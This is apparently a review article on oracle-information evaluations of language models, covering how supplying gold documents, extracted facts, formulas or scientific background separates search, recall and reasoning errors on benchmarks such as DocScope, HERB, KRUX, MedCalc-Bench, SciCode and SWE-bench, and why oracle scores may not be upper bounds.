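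Their system divided the filings into overlapping pieces of about 1,024 tokens and gave the five best matches to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The researchers then restricted the search, first to the correct filing and then to the correct pages. The table gives percentages. The numerical answers come from the 50 questions that ask for a financial figure.

| Where the system searched | Correct filing found | Correct pages found | Numerical answers correct |
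|---|---|---|---|
| All filings, best standard method | 93 | 46 | 12 |
| Correct filing only | 100 | 60 | 26 |
| Correct pages only | 100 | 100 | 34 |

The standard method nearly always found the correct filing but missed more than half of the correct pages. Kobeissi and Langlais therefore conclude that the search's main weakness is finding the right page. They trained a model to rank pages, which raised the share of correct numerical answers to 30%. This exceeds the 26% they had treated as an upper bound, because that figure came from a run that still used ordinary search within the filing.

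The table also shows that the system got 33 of the 50 numerical questions wrong even with the correct pages. This suggests that most of the accuracy was lost after the search, a point that receives less attention in the paper. The scoring was not especially strict, since it accepted any response containing a number within about 3% of one in the reference answer. A larger model might do much better with the same pages, but the researchers tested only one model. The smaller differences are also uncertain because there were so few questions. For example, supplying the pages as well as the filing led to four more correct answers.

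### From the page to the fact

*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to regions and facts within each page. The benchmark has 1,124 questions about 273 PDF documents, which average 51 pages and contain many tables and charts. For each question, human annotators marked the relevant pages, the regions on those pages and the facts in each region, such as a hospital ward's overall score of 65%.

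The researchers tested four models with three levels of help:

1. The prompt contained only the relevant pages.
2. It also gave the coordinates of the relevant regions.
3. It also stated the facts.

Supplying the pages raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 4.1 points and that of Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, by 11.6. Adding the coordinates helped very little. Supplying the facts produced the largest gain for all four models. Given the facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 92.0%, up from about 70% on the ordinary test, and the much smaller Ministral3-8B reached 78.6%, up from about 36%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is reading the page accurately enough to extract the facts.

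The design may exaggerate this result. The researchers gave the regions as text coordinates, which models may be poor at using. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 only the relevant pages sometimes led them to draw a small box around the wrong row of a table when they had to mark the evidence themselves. The gain from regions might have been larger with cropped images instead. The list of facts corrects misreadings but also leaves out everything irrelevant, and if the question asks for a single figure, the list may contain the answer.

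The researchers also sorted nearly 200 errors by hand according to the stage at which they occurred, and the results support part of the diagnosis. Of the errors made while extracting facts from roughly the right place, 76.5% involved misreading a table, chart or piece of text. Misreading is therefore a real problem, even if the oracle gain overstates its size.

The models also differed by about 13 points when they had all the facts. Feng and colleagues attribute this difference to reasoning ability. In the hand-checked sample, errors at the final stage came mostly from misunderstanding the question or from faulty reasoning and calculation.

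### From the fact to the conclusion

The JP1 experiment by Tsunokake and colleagues supplied conclusions as well as facts. An expert confirmed that all the passages chosen as oracle facts were relevant, and judged 74% of them essential for answering. The researchers generated ten answers to each of the ten support questions in every setting. The original version of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model they trained on the manuals, checked the answers against lists of required points that the researchers had drawn up by interviewing an expert. In a preliminary test, its verdicts contradicted an expert's on only 3 of 100 answers.

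After training on the manuals, the model had little difficulty producing the facts, and reasoning became the next bottleneck. It still made errors when given the conclusions, so it also had trouble writing a complete answer. GPT-4o, a stronger model without the extra training, benefited from both the facts and the conclusions, scoring above 90% with the latter.

That last figure depends on how much the conclusions revealed. In a pilot test, an earlier version of GPT-4 answered only seven of the ten questions correctly when given the conclusions. The researchers decided that the other three required a way of thinking specific to the product, so they added guidance on what to emphasise and how to explain it. The score above 90% is therefore partly a result of adjusting the help to cover what a model lacked.

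The same prompts revealed a side effect of training. When the researchers trained the model on the manuals without mixing in general Japanese text, it memorised the relevant passages slightly better, but it scored lower throughout training when given the conclusions. It had learned more about JP1 but lost some of its ability to write a good answer. An ordinary accuracy score would have combined the two effects.

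### Failing with exactly the right evidence

If the supplied evidence is complete, any remaining errors should come from reading, reasoning or the test itself. The HERB benchmark can be used to examine these errors with little interference from a model's prior knowledge, because the company it describes is fictional. To build it, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, used language models to generate the records of a software firm with 530 employees and 30 products. The 39,190 items include chat messages, meeting transcripts, documents and code changes. One question is which customer has the most unresolved bugs in a product.

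The researchers tested models with less and less irrelevant material. The table gives average scores out of 100, which combine ratings of the written answers with a measure of how many requested items, such as names and links, were correct.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Search tools for the whole company | 32.96 | 25.41 |
| Search tools for one product's records | 43.41 | 41.86 |
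| All records for that product in the prompt | 38.84 | 76.55 |
| Only the evidence linked to the question | 61.73 | 85.76 |

Gemini's main problem was search. It gained 35 points when it could read all of a product's records instead of searching them, and only 9 more when the irrelevant records were removed. GPT-4o had trouble picking out the relevant material in a long prompt, which better search could partly solve. It did slightly worse with all the records than with search, but gained 23 points when it received only the evidence. The models performed similarly when searching within one product's records, so nobody could have predicted from those results which of them would benefit from a longer prompt.

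Even with exactly the right evidence, the highest score was Gemini's 85.76 out of 100. To find out why models still failed, the researchers examined 50 questions on which Gemini had scored zero and 50 on which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had scored zero. Gemini reasoned incorrectly on 32, overlooked part of the evidence on 16 and gave no answer on 2. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned incorrectly on 24, overlooked part of the evidence on 11 and gave no answer on 15.

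In one typical reasoning error, the models were asked who had worked on the previous release of a product and named people on the current team who had only discussed documents from that release. The correct answer was the people who had written those documents or reported the release's bugs. On questions about active bugs, the models counted bugs that customers had reported again but left out those that nobody had fixed.

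Some of these errors may have occurred because the prompt left out a rule that the answer depends on, which can happen even when it contains every relevant document. Choubey and colleagues produced the reference answers by applying steps they had designed for each type of question. They gave the models the evidence but not the steps, and they note that the models had to rely on their own understanding of how companies work. For example, who counts as having worked on a release is partly a convention, like the choice of body weight in the Cockcroft-Gault formula.

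### Whether the model already knew

Oracle documents help locate where a pipeline loses accuracy, because each level of help removes a known part of the task. They are much less useful for determining what the model had stored. BERT's improvement from 1.4% to 98.1% on birth dates could mean that it had never stored the dates or that it could not recall them.

Documents that do not contain the answer are more informative about what the model itself contributes. On their largest set of statements, Petroni and colleagues found that giving BERT the oracle passage improved its answer on 34.0% of the questions and made it worse on 3.6%. The passage contained the answer in nearly all the improved cases. When the answer was absent, BERT still improved on 1.4% of all questions and got worse on only 0.1%. In those improved cases, BERT must have combined the passage with something it had learned in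 training. It may have recalled the fact from a related clue, or the passage may only have helped it narrow down the possibilities.

Questions that need several documents make the problem worse. If a model fails the question about Canada without any articles, it may not know the year 1867, or it may know the year and make a mistake with the Roman numerals. Supplying every article at once does not show which fact the model needed. An evaluator would have to ask about each fact separately, without documents, and compare those answers with the model's answer to the full question.

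The 42 short closed-book questions in the JP1 experiment are a test of this kind. Accuracy on them peaked at the same stage of training as the model's unaided score on the support questions. This makes it more likely that the improvement came from learning the facts and not just from getting better at answering support questions.

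## Supplying expert knowledge: science, medicine and code

Expert background, such as a formula or the theory behind a simulation, usually leaves the model more to work out than a document that answers a factual question. This should make knowledge and reasoning easier to separate, because the supplied knowledge is not itself the answer. But the people and models that write expert background often include some of the reasoning too.

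### Facts from a stronger model's reasoning

KRUX takes its oracle information from another model's reasoning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, apply it in four steps:

1. A source model, such as DeepSeek-R1, reasons through a question in writing.
2. DeepSeek-R1 reads that reasoning and lists each fact, definition or mechanism in it as a separate sentence. Its instructions are to leave out anything specific to the question.
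3. The researchers put the list in front of the original question.
4. The model under test answers. The researchers repeat this five times with the facts in a different random order and average the scores.

They tested a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They also trained copies of each on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written about mathematics, science or both. Qwen-BOTH is the Qwen copy trained on both subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GPQA.

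| Model | Without R1's facts | With R1's facts | Gain from facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2 | 47.2 | 13.0 |
| Qwen-BOTH | 40.8 | 54.5 | 13.7 |
| Gain from training | 6.6 | 7.3 | |

The two effects are nearly additive. If they were exactly additive, Qwen-BOTH would have scored 53.8% with the facts. The interaction, which is the difference between that figure and its actual score, is only 0.7 points. This version of GPQA has 448 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the true interaction could easily be a few points above or below zero.

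Ordinary Qwen given R1's facts also did better than Qwen-BOTH without them. Li and colleagues conclude that retrieving relevant knowledge from the model's weights is a critical bottleneck in scientific problem-solving.

The table resembles the two-by-two design described earlier, but its rows differ in training, not in the prompt. Even ordinary Qwen wrote out some reasoning, so there is no direct run. Training may also have taught Qwen-BOTH new science, since about half of its examples covered scientific subjects. The copy trained only on mathematics is a cleaner comparison, and its results are similar. It scored 39.5% without R1's facts and 53.5% with them, which gives an interaction of 1.1 points.

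In the column without R1's facts, Qwen received facts extracted from its own reasoning. It scored 35.3% with no facts, and using that score instead would reduce the gain from R1's facts to 11.9 points and raise the interaction to 1.7. For the trained copies, Li and colleagues list identical scores with no facts and with the model's own facts, so it is unclear which they measured.

The effects are further from additive on some tests. The next table shows the interaction, in percentage points, on GPQA and on parts of MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and LabBench (which covers practical biology).

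| Test | Qwen and Qwen-BOTH | Llama and Llama-BOTH |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| LabBench | −0.4 | +4.2 |

On MMLU-Pro, R1's facts added 9.8 points to Qwen's score but only 5.9 to Qwen-BOTH's. The smaller gain would make sense if training on reasoning helps a model recall some of the same facts unaided. The LabBench figures are less reliable because the score averages three tasks, one of which has only 33 questions.

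### Did the facts contain the answers?

Li and colleagues checked in two ways whether the facts leaked answers. They read the facts extracted from 100 samples of reasoning and found none that revealed the final answer. They also gave each model the facts from its own reasoning and saw no significant change in scores, which they took as evidence that the facts did not contain answers.

This second check cannot rule out leakage from R1's facts. Suppose Qwen reasons to option C, and one of the extracted facts points to C. Given that fact, Qwen will probably choose C again, so its score will stay the same whether or not C is correct. R1 is a much stronger model, so a fact that points to its conclusion will more often point to the correct option and raise Qwen's score.

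In one of the published examples, the supplied facts do seem to give away the answer. The question describes a treatment that makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene, and asks which of four things is not involved: a lariat (a loop of RNA), antisense, R-loops or a polyA tail. One fact from Qwen's own reasoning is that inducing exon skipping in this way "does not involve R-loops", which directly answers the question. R1's list is less direct, but it includes the statements that R-loops are not directly involved in this kind of splicing and that adding a polyA tail is unrelated to exon skipping. A model could use these two statements to rule out the lariat and antisense without thinking about the treatment.

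The gain also depends on which model extracts the facts. When a Qwen3 model extracted them instead of DeepSeek-R1, R1's facts raised Qwen's GPQA score by 8.5 points rather than 13.0, and Qwen-BOTH's by 9.8 rather than 13.7. The effects are still nearly additive, with an interaction of 1.3 points, but the knowledge gain is about a third smaller. Li and colleagues acknowledge that supplying facts also narrows the model's search for a solution, so the gain may overstate the benefit of recall alone.

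### Better use of facts the model already has

The gain from R1's facts could mean either that Qwen lacked them or that it had failed to recall them. Li and colleagues investigated this with the copies trained only on mathematics, which did better than the ordinary models on science questions. The training might have taught them new facts or made them better at recalling facts they already had.

The researchers extracted facts from the mathematics-trained models' reasoning and turned each into a multiple-choice question, such as what causes hyperfine structure in a type of spectroscopy. Ordinary Qwen correctly answered 72.3% of the questions on facts from GPQA, and its mathematics-trained copy answered 73.0%. On facts from MMLU-Pro, the scores were 82.5% and 81.5%. The two Llama models also scored within about two points of each other, so mathematics training does not seem to have added much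 scientific knowledge.

Li and colleagues then gave these facts to the ordinary models. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen scored 63.7% with facts from its mathematics-trained copy and 59.0% with facts from its own reasoning. Llama scored 53.9% and 47.7%, respectively. They infer that the trained models had much the same knowledge but were better at recalling the relevant facts. This fits the WikiProfile finding that models often store facts they cannot readily recall.

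The evidence on GPQA is weaker. The trained copy's facts raised Qwen's score by 2.7 points, or about 12 questions, which could be chance. The leakage problem also applies, because a model that reasons better will produce more statements that point to the right option. Two models with the same average on the multiple-choice questions may also have learned different facts.

Another result suggests that mathematics training has a limited effect on recall. Li and colleagues selected 1,260 questions that o3-mini or o4-mini answered wrongly with little reasoning but correctly with much more. Only 88 contained no numerical quantities. Ordinary Qwen answered 11 of these correctly, the mathematics-trained copy answered 12 and the science-trained copy answered 21. If mathematics training greatly improved recall in general, it would probably have helped more with these questions, although 88 is a small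 sample.

### Formulas for medical calculations

A published formula is cleaner oracle information than facts extracted from reasoning, because it is the same for every patient and cannot contain any one patient's answer. Krohn-Grimberghe tested two Chinese models on MedCalc-Bench with three prompts. The plain prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The second supplied the calculator's specification, which includes the formula or scoring rules. The third also gave a procedure to follow. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

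| Prompt | GLM-4.6V (1,100 questions) | GLM-4.7 (275 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51.9 | 36.0 |
| With the formula | 81.5 | 85.5 |
| With the formula and guided steps | 82.0 | 84.0 |

The guided steps had almost no effect. With them, GLM-4.6V gave six more correct answers and GLM-4.7 gave four fewer. Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that the formula accounts for nearly all the improvement.

That conclusion would need a fourth condition, with the guided steps but no formula. The steps told the model to list the patient's hospital visits in order, choose one, take the values from it, convert the units and calculate. They might have helped considerably even without the formula. If so, some of the 30-point gain could have come from either addition, but all of it would have been credited to the formula because the formula was added first.

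The guided steps also included a rule to use values from the first emergency or inpatient admission and ignore earlier outpatient visits unless a value was missing. This rule is a convention of the benchmark, so a model could not work it out by reasoning harder. For the man with two creatinine values, GLM-4.7 had chosen the outpatient value. With the guided steps, a model chose the correct value and reached 30.28 mL/min.

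The formula prompt adds the formula to the plain prompt and also changes the instructions. Krohn-Grimberghe describes it as the plain prompt with the specification added, but the template in the appendix drops the instruction to think step by step and tells the model to list every value and its unit before giving the answer. Listing the values is a form of written reasoning and may have reduced errors even without the formula.

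GLM-4.7 is the newer model, but its plain score was 16 points lower than GLM-4.6V's. The researcher ran the two models through different software. Both could run Python, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V used it for some of its arithmetic, although the prompt did not tell it to. If so, its plain score includes help from a tool, and supplying the formula might have added more than 30 points for a model without one. GLM-4.7 gained 49.5 points, but that gain was measured on a quarter of the questions.

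Arithmetic certainly caused some errors. Without tools, GLM-4.7 calculated 0.9938 to the power of 53 as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. That error of about 0.75% is within the benchmark's 5% tolerance, but several such errors in one calculation might exceed it.

Some of the gain from supplying the formula may have little to do with memory, because several calculators have more than one valid version. CKD-EPI, an equation for kidney function, has 2009 and 2021 versions, and MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease, has a newer version called MELD 3.0. A model may recall one version perfectly and still lose the point because the grading uses another. The specification gives the model the formula and also shows which version the grading uses.

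The prompts for the formula runs also left out guidance on converting units, which Krohn-Grimberghe realised only at the end. This gap in the oracle information may have caused some of the remaining errors and made the scores too low.

To estimate how high scores could go, Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model with search and other tools, the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V missed even when given the formula and guided steps. It solved 140 of them. Adding these to GLM-4.6V's 902 correct answers gives 1,042 out of 1,100, or 94.7%, which Krohn-Grimberghe calls a conservative upper bound.

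No single model achieved this score. The calculation assumes that GPT-5.2-Thinking would have solved all 902 questions that GLM-4.6V got right, which it never attempted. If it had missed 5% of them, its total would have been about 90.6%. Krohn-Grimberghe also gives an optimistic figure of 97.4%, which counts 19 errors blamed on the benchmark and 10 ambiguous cases as correct.

The audit estimates that recalling formulas accounts for about 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13, and finding the right values in the patient note for 3 to 5. The large share for formulas is plausible despite the problems above, because both models improved so much. The arithmetic estimate is less convincing because it comes from the gap between the GLM models and GPT-5.2-Thinking, which may also be better at reading patient notes.

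### Background for research code

In programming, the supplied knowledge can be a page of theory that the model must turn into working code. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contains 80 research problems, mostly from scripts that scientists used in their own work. The problems are divided into a total of 338 steps, and the model writes a Python function for each one. A problem counts as solved only if every step passes its tests. Scientists also wrote optional background for the steps.

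Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, completed 26.0% of the steps without the background and 35.4% with it. It solved 3 of the 65 whole problems in the test set (4.6%) without the background and 8 (12.3%) with it. All ten models completed more steps with the background.

These gains reflect supplied reasoning as well as supplied facts, because the background contains "the necessary knowledge and reasoning steps". In the baseline prompt, which left out the background, the researchers told the model to recall useful knowledge itself. The gains are therefore better evidence of knowledge the model could not readily recall than gains over a bare question would be.

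Tian and colleagues also gave three models correct solutions to the earlier steps of a problem, without the background. The models generally did better on a step when they were given more of these solutions, but their scores began to fall when there were more than nine. The researchers suggest that the prompts may have become too long for the models to handle well.

### When the remaining errors belong to the test

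By mid-2026, the best scores on SciCode had stalled at about 60% of steps, even with the background in the prompt. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *SciCode-Verified* that most of the remaining errors came from the test. An evaluator who assumed that the background supplied everything a model needed would probably have attributed these errors to models' difficulty in turning theory into code.

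A check of all 65 test problems found 263 defects, of which 192 caused the tests to reject correct solutions. In one problem, the model has to factor a matrix by a standard method, and two conventions for the last column give valid results with opposite signs. The test accepted only one convention, which the prompt did not specify. In another problem, the reference solution had a sign error, and some tests required more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic can provide. Recognising most of the 192 defects required specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics.

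The researchers dropped one problem that had no unique answer, corrected the rest and retested twelve models with the background supplied. Scores rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on individual steps, and from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems. GPT-5.6 Sol's step score rose from 58.2% to 98.3%, so nearly all of its apparent remaining errors disappeared.

Corrections can supply information. The largest group of defects was 77 conventions that the prompt had left open, and stating them tells the model something new. Hu and colleagues argue that they added only what a well-posed problem requires. That seems right for a choice between two equally valid signs, which scientific knowledge could not settle. The researchers also made eight tests stricter.

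The corrections also changed the ranking. Seed 2.1 Pro had the highest original score on whole problems but came sixth on the corrected test. Its original lead was only one problem, with 17 of 64 solved against 16 for the next model. Most of the scores come from a single run, so rerunning the same test might also have changed some places. A clearer improvement is that the corrected test separates models that scored about the same on the original. GPT-5.5 solved two more problems than DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on the original and eight more on the corrected version.

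Hu and colleagues also tested five models without the background. The table shows the percentages of steps and whole problems solved on the corrected test.

| Model | Steps, without | Steps, with | Problems, without | Problems, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 95.1 | 65.6 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5 | 97.2 | 51.6 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9 | 92.3 | 57.8 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 68.1 | 90.2 | 46.4 | 78.1 |
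| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 62.8 | 83.7 | 40.6 | 68.8 |

The background added 10 to 22 points on steps and 20 to 36 on whole problems. The second range is higher because one failed step fails the whole problem. A faulty test can also hide the benefit of oracle information, since a correct solution that the test rejects counts as wrong with or without the background.

### What the background actually supplied

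To find out why the background helped, Hu and colleagues examined 31 steps that at least two of three leading models failed without it and passed with it. They found four kinds of failure that they could attribute to the models, only one of which is clearly a missing fact. In a problem about light scattering from layered material, the models used the wrong value for the momentum transferred by light that bounces straight back, which should be twice the light's own momentum.

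In another case, the models had to derive an equation for a row of tiny particles held by laser light. The supplied background works through the derivation. Without it, the models produced three incompatible equations. Claude Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the laser trap, Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled it, and GPT-5.5 left out a shift in frequency. They may have known all the physics and still failed to combine it correctly.

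The third case is more surprising, because the prompt already contained the necessary information. The problem specified an unusual form of a standard method, but all three models used the textbook form. They used the specified form once the background repeated the equations at the point where they were needed.

The last kind of failure was careless implementation. In a simulation of moving particles, the models chose the right method but made mistakes such as halving a time step they had already halved. The supplied background worked as a check on the code.

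Missing knowledge may not explain all these gains. Hu and colleagues call the failures knowledge gaps and note that the two weaker DeepSeek models lost more points without the background, but weaker models would also make more mistakes in derivations and code. The researchers do not report how many of the 31 steps fall into each group, so the share of the gain due to missing facts is unknown.

### Documentation and finished solutions

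Programmers often need knowledge of a software library more than scientific theory. In *CodeRAG-Bench*, Wang, Asai and colleagues (2024) collected "canonical" documents for several existing programming tests to estimate how much an ideal search system could help. These documents differ greatly in how much they reveal. The table gives GPT-4o's scores.

| Test | Oracle document | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
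| HumanEval, short functions | The problem with its solution | 75.6 | 92.6 |
| DS-1000, data science | Entries from library manuals | 52.7 | 51.2 |
| ODEX, many libraries | Entries from library manuals | 44.6 | 44.2 |
| SWE-bench Lite, repairs to real software | The files that the correct repair edits | 2.3 | 30.7 |

On HumanEval, the oracle document contains the solution, so the model has little to do except copy it. StarCoder2-7B, a small model for code, went from 31.7% to 94.5% with this document, but that gain doesn't measure what the model knew. More surprisingly, some models often failed even with the solution in the prompt. Llama3-8B reached only 65.2%, and these failures must come from how the model used the prompt.

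The library manuals are much closer to pure knowledge, and they did not help GPT-4o on either test. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong models had already memorised the common libraries these tests mostly use. Some weaker models did benefit: CodeLlama-7B's score on ODEX rose from 35.8% to 41.0%. GPT-4o's score rose from 20.7% to 27.6% on a harder part of ODEX, which would support this explanation. But every score reported for this part is a multiple of 1/29, so it probably contains only 29 problems, and GPT-4o would have solved just two more of them with the manuals.

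On SWE-bench Lite, the oracle files at least showed GPT-4o where to make the repair. Finding the right place in a large program is more a search problem than a matter of programming knowledge, so part of the 28-point gain came from skipping that search.

### Hints inserted into failed reasoning

The studies described so far supply information before the model starts working. Lee and colleagues instead inserted it into attempts that were already going wrong. They tested eight small models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families on 93 competition mathematics problems and on GPQA questions without the answer options. They kept only problems that a model solved in 25 to 75% of its attempts, to exclude those that were too easy or too hard.

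They interrupted failed attempts 20, 50, 80 or 90% of the way through. From each point, the model continued with no addition, a relevant hint, a hint for another problem, or a prompt to reconsider such as "Wait, let me double-check." This compares further thinking with added information from the same point, so differences between attempts cannot explain the result. Where all eight ordinary continuations had failed, prompts to reconsider helped modestly and relevant hints helped much more.

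Lee and colleagues call these points "knowledge bottlenecks", but the model's weights must usually have contained the knowledge it needed, because the model had solved the same problem in other attempts. It may have been stuck because it had already taken a wrong approach.

For Qwen3-4B, the researchers also sampled more continuations from 76 points where the first eight had all failed. At 28 of those points, at least one of 64 continuations succeeded. Relevant hints still helped much more than prompts to reconsider at these 28 points, even though the model could succeed there alone.

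DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved each problem and then wrote a hint for it. The hints for science questions mainly gave missing knowledge, but those for mathematics described the key strategy, which is part of the reasoning that the tested model was supposed to do. The researchers searched the hints for the text of the correct answer and found four matches, all coincidental. This search would miss a hint that left only one trivial step.

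Lee and colleagues then trained small models to ask for information themselves. Their system, FlyBy, lets a model send short questions to a stronger model that cannot see the original problem. On 1,158 hard problems, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 21.2% for Qwen3-4B and 46.0% for the version trained this way. When the trained model chose to ask, the reply raised its chance of success by 5.3 percentage points on average, while further thinking made almost no difference.

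One problem was to calculate the twisting force of the wind on an antenna. The model got an implausibly small result and generated a question about how to calculate drag on a cylinder. The reply said that the relevant area is the diameter times the length. The model then identified its error, which was using the area of the circular end, and corrected its answer. Two of eight continuations from before the reply succeeded, compared with all eight from after it. By Lee and colleagues' definition, two successes mean that the model did not lack knowledge at that point, but supplying a single fact still corrected the error.

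The researchers also tested whether the replies leaked answers. They gave Qwen3-4B the original questions with thinking turned off, and its accuracy rose only from 10.2% to 12.2% when they added a reply. This suggests the replies rarely contained the answer, although a model with thinking turned off may miss an answer that takes one easy step to work out from the reply. Lee and colleagues do not report the same test for the hints in their first experiment, which came from a model that had already solved the problems.

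## Why an oracle run may not be an upper bound

Some oracle scores have already been exceeded, although evaluators often treat them as upper bounds. They reason that if a model answers 73% of the questions with the right documents in its prompt, no search system could get it above 73%. But on BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.4 scored higher by searching than GPT-4.1 did with all the evidence supplied. The 94.7% "upper bound" for MedCalc-Bench combined the answers of two different models.

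### What a true bound would need

Keep the model, the questions and the instructions fixed, and let S(I) be the score when the prompt contains information I. An oracle run measures S(I*) for one choice of information, I*. The best possible score is the highest S(I) over all the information that the comparison allows. Since I* is one of those choices,

S(I*) ≤ max S(I)

Apart from chance variation, the oracle score is a *lower* bound on what the model could achieve with the right information. It is also an upper bound only if no other permitted information would produce a higher score. Permitted information can't include the answers themselves, because a prompt that stated them would outscore any other prompt.

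Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the case for a bound rests on four assumptions:

1. The supplied information is complete. Otherwise, a system that found the missing part could score higher.
2. No other information would help more. Even complete information may come in a form that the model handles badly.
3. Extra text never hurts. If it does, shortening the supplied text could raise the score.
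4. The model uses what it gets. If it overlooks or misreads the information, a clearer layout or a second attempt could raise the score.

The second assumption is just the bound in other words. The other three are the usual reasons for believing it.

### Incomplete information

Before attributing a wrong answer to a model, an evaluator needs to know whether the prompt contained enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for this. A context is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even an incorrect one, so a person or model can apply the test without the answer key. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

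The researchers applied the test with Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples. One of the question sets they then tested was Musique, where each question requires two to four linked facts and comes with 20 passages. Gemini labelled the passages insufficient for 55.4% of the questions, so an evaluator who used them as oracle information would apparently give the model too little in more than half of cases. Some of these labels may be wrong, because none of the 115 examples came from Musique.

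Strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well when the context was sufficient. When it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining, but they were right in 35 to 62% of cases. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often failed even with sufficient context.

Some of the correct answers from insufficient context were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the model supplied the missing information itself. One question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context listed the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so the role had to come from the model's training. Whether a context is complete therefore depends partly on the model, since the same passages may be enough for a strong model but not for a weak one.

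In programming, an oracle prompt may leave out code that the model needs. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, along with the changes that resolved them. Their oracle prompt contains the files that the reference fix edited, which average 1.7 per problem in projects of about 3,000 files. They acknowledge that these files may not show how the code interacts with the rest of the program. Claude 2, the best model in their initial tests, solved 1.96% of the problems with files from a keyword search and 4.8% with the oracle files.

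A failure in this oracle run does not prove that the files were insufficient. Claude 2 solved 110 problems, and SWE-Llama, which the researchers had trained for the task, solved 91. Claude 2 solved only 42% of those 91, so it failed on about 50 problems that SWE-Llama solved with the same files.

### Can an agent beat the oracle files?

An agent that explores the whole program might do better than a model that receives only the edited files, if those files leave out something important. *BackportBench* (Zhong, Huang and He, 2025) collects 202 cases in which developers adapted a security fix from one version of a program to another, usually older, version. Models were given the original fix and had to adapt it in the same way. In the oracle run, the prompt contained the files that needed changing, while in the agent run, the model could explore both versions of the program using SWE-agent,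 a set of tools for browsing and editing code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first for the agent run and then for the oracle run.

| Model | Python (112) | Java (67) | JavaScript (23) | All (202) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.1 / 79.5 | 46.3 / 53.7 | 43.5 / 60.9 | 70.8 / 68.8 |
| GPT-5 | 78.6 / 75.9 | 44.8 / 62.7 | 34.8 / 60.9 | 62.4 / 69.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 82.1 / 77.7 | 43.3 / 56.7 | 56.5 / 60.9 | 66.3 / 68.8 |

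All three models did better on Python as agents, while the oracle files gave better results on Java and JavaScript. Claude solved only four more problems overall as an agent than with the oracle files, but 13 more on Python. Of the 32 problems that required changes to the logic or structure of the fix, it solved 20 as an agent and 13 with the oracle files. One would expect this if the hardest problems require knowledge of other parts of the program.

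The agent may instead have scored higher because it could notice a mistake and try again, while the oracle run could not. Claude produced no valid change in 21 of its 63 failures with the oracle files. If five of those had been valid and correct, the oracle run would have scored higher overall. The oracle files may also have added little information, because the original fix, which both runs included, already pointed to the right files in all but four cases. The Python results show that the oracle score was not an upper bound for these models, but they don't show that missing files were the reason.

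### Information that works better than gold passages

Even when the supplied passages contain the right facts, another text may convey them better. *Thought-Retriever* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for language models. After answering a question about some documents, the model condenses the question and answer into a short summary, called a thought. For each new question, the system searches both the original documents and the stored thoughts.

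The researchers compared this with an oracle that they introduced as a theoretical upper bound. The oracle selected the original passages whose wording overlapped most with the reference answer. The same model wrote the answers in both cases, with the same limit on prompt length. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how closely each answer matches the reference.

| Task | Strongest search system | Oracle passages | Thought-Retriever |
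|---|---|---|---|
| Write a paper's abstract | 0.245 | 0.278 | 0.290 |
| Summarise five papers | 0.240 | 0.255 | 0.275 |
| Write a related-work section | 0.211 | 0.214 | 0.216 |
| Government reports | 0.229 | 0.255 | 0.232 |
| News events | 0.235 | 0.245 | 0.238 |

Thought-Retriever beat the supposed upper bound on three of the five tasks. Feng and colleagues explain that original passages contain repetition and irrelevant detail, so summaries fit more useful information into the same space. This is plausible for tasks that draw on a whole paper. The oracle was also limited because it scored each passage separately, so it could choose several with much the same content.

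The margins are small, and two of the three wins come from tasks with only 30 cases. Leakage is also possible. To build the store of thoughts, the researchers had models write questions about each paper, and some of those models saw its abstract. That is fair for the related-work task, where the abstract is part of the input. If they did the same for the abstract-writing task, the questions could have hinted at the abstract the model was supposed to write.

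The source of a passage may matter as well as its form. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) trained Pythia, a model whose training text is public, to answer TriviaQA questions from a document, or to say "I don't know" if the document was no use. Their main score combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of answerable questions it got right. Pythia scored 58.6 with documents from an ordinary search, 60.6 with the gold documents that come with TriviaQA, and 68.3 with gold documents from its own training text.

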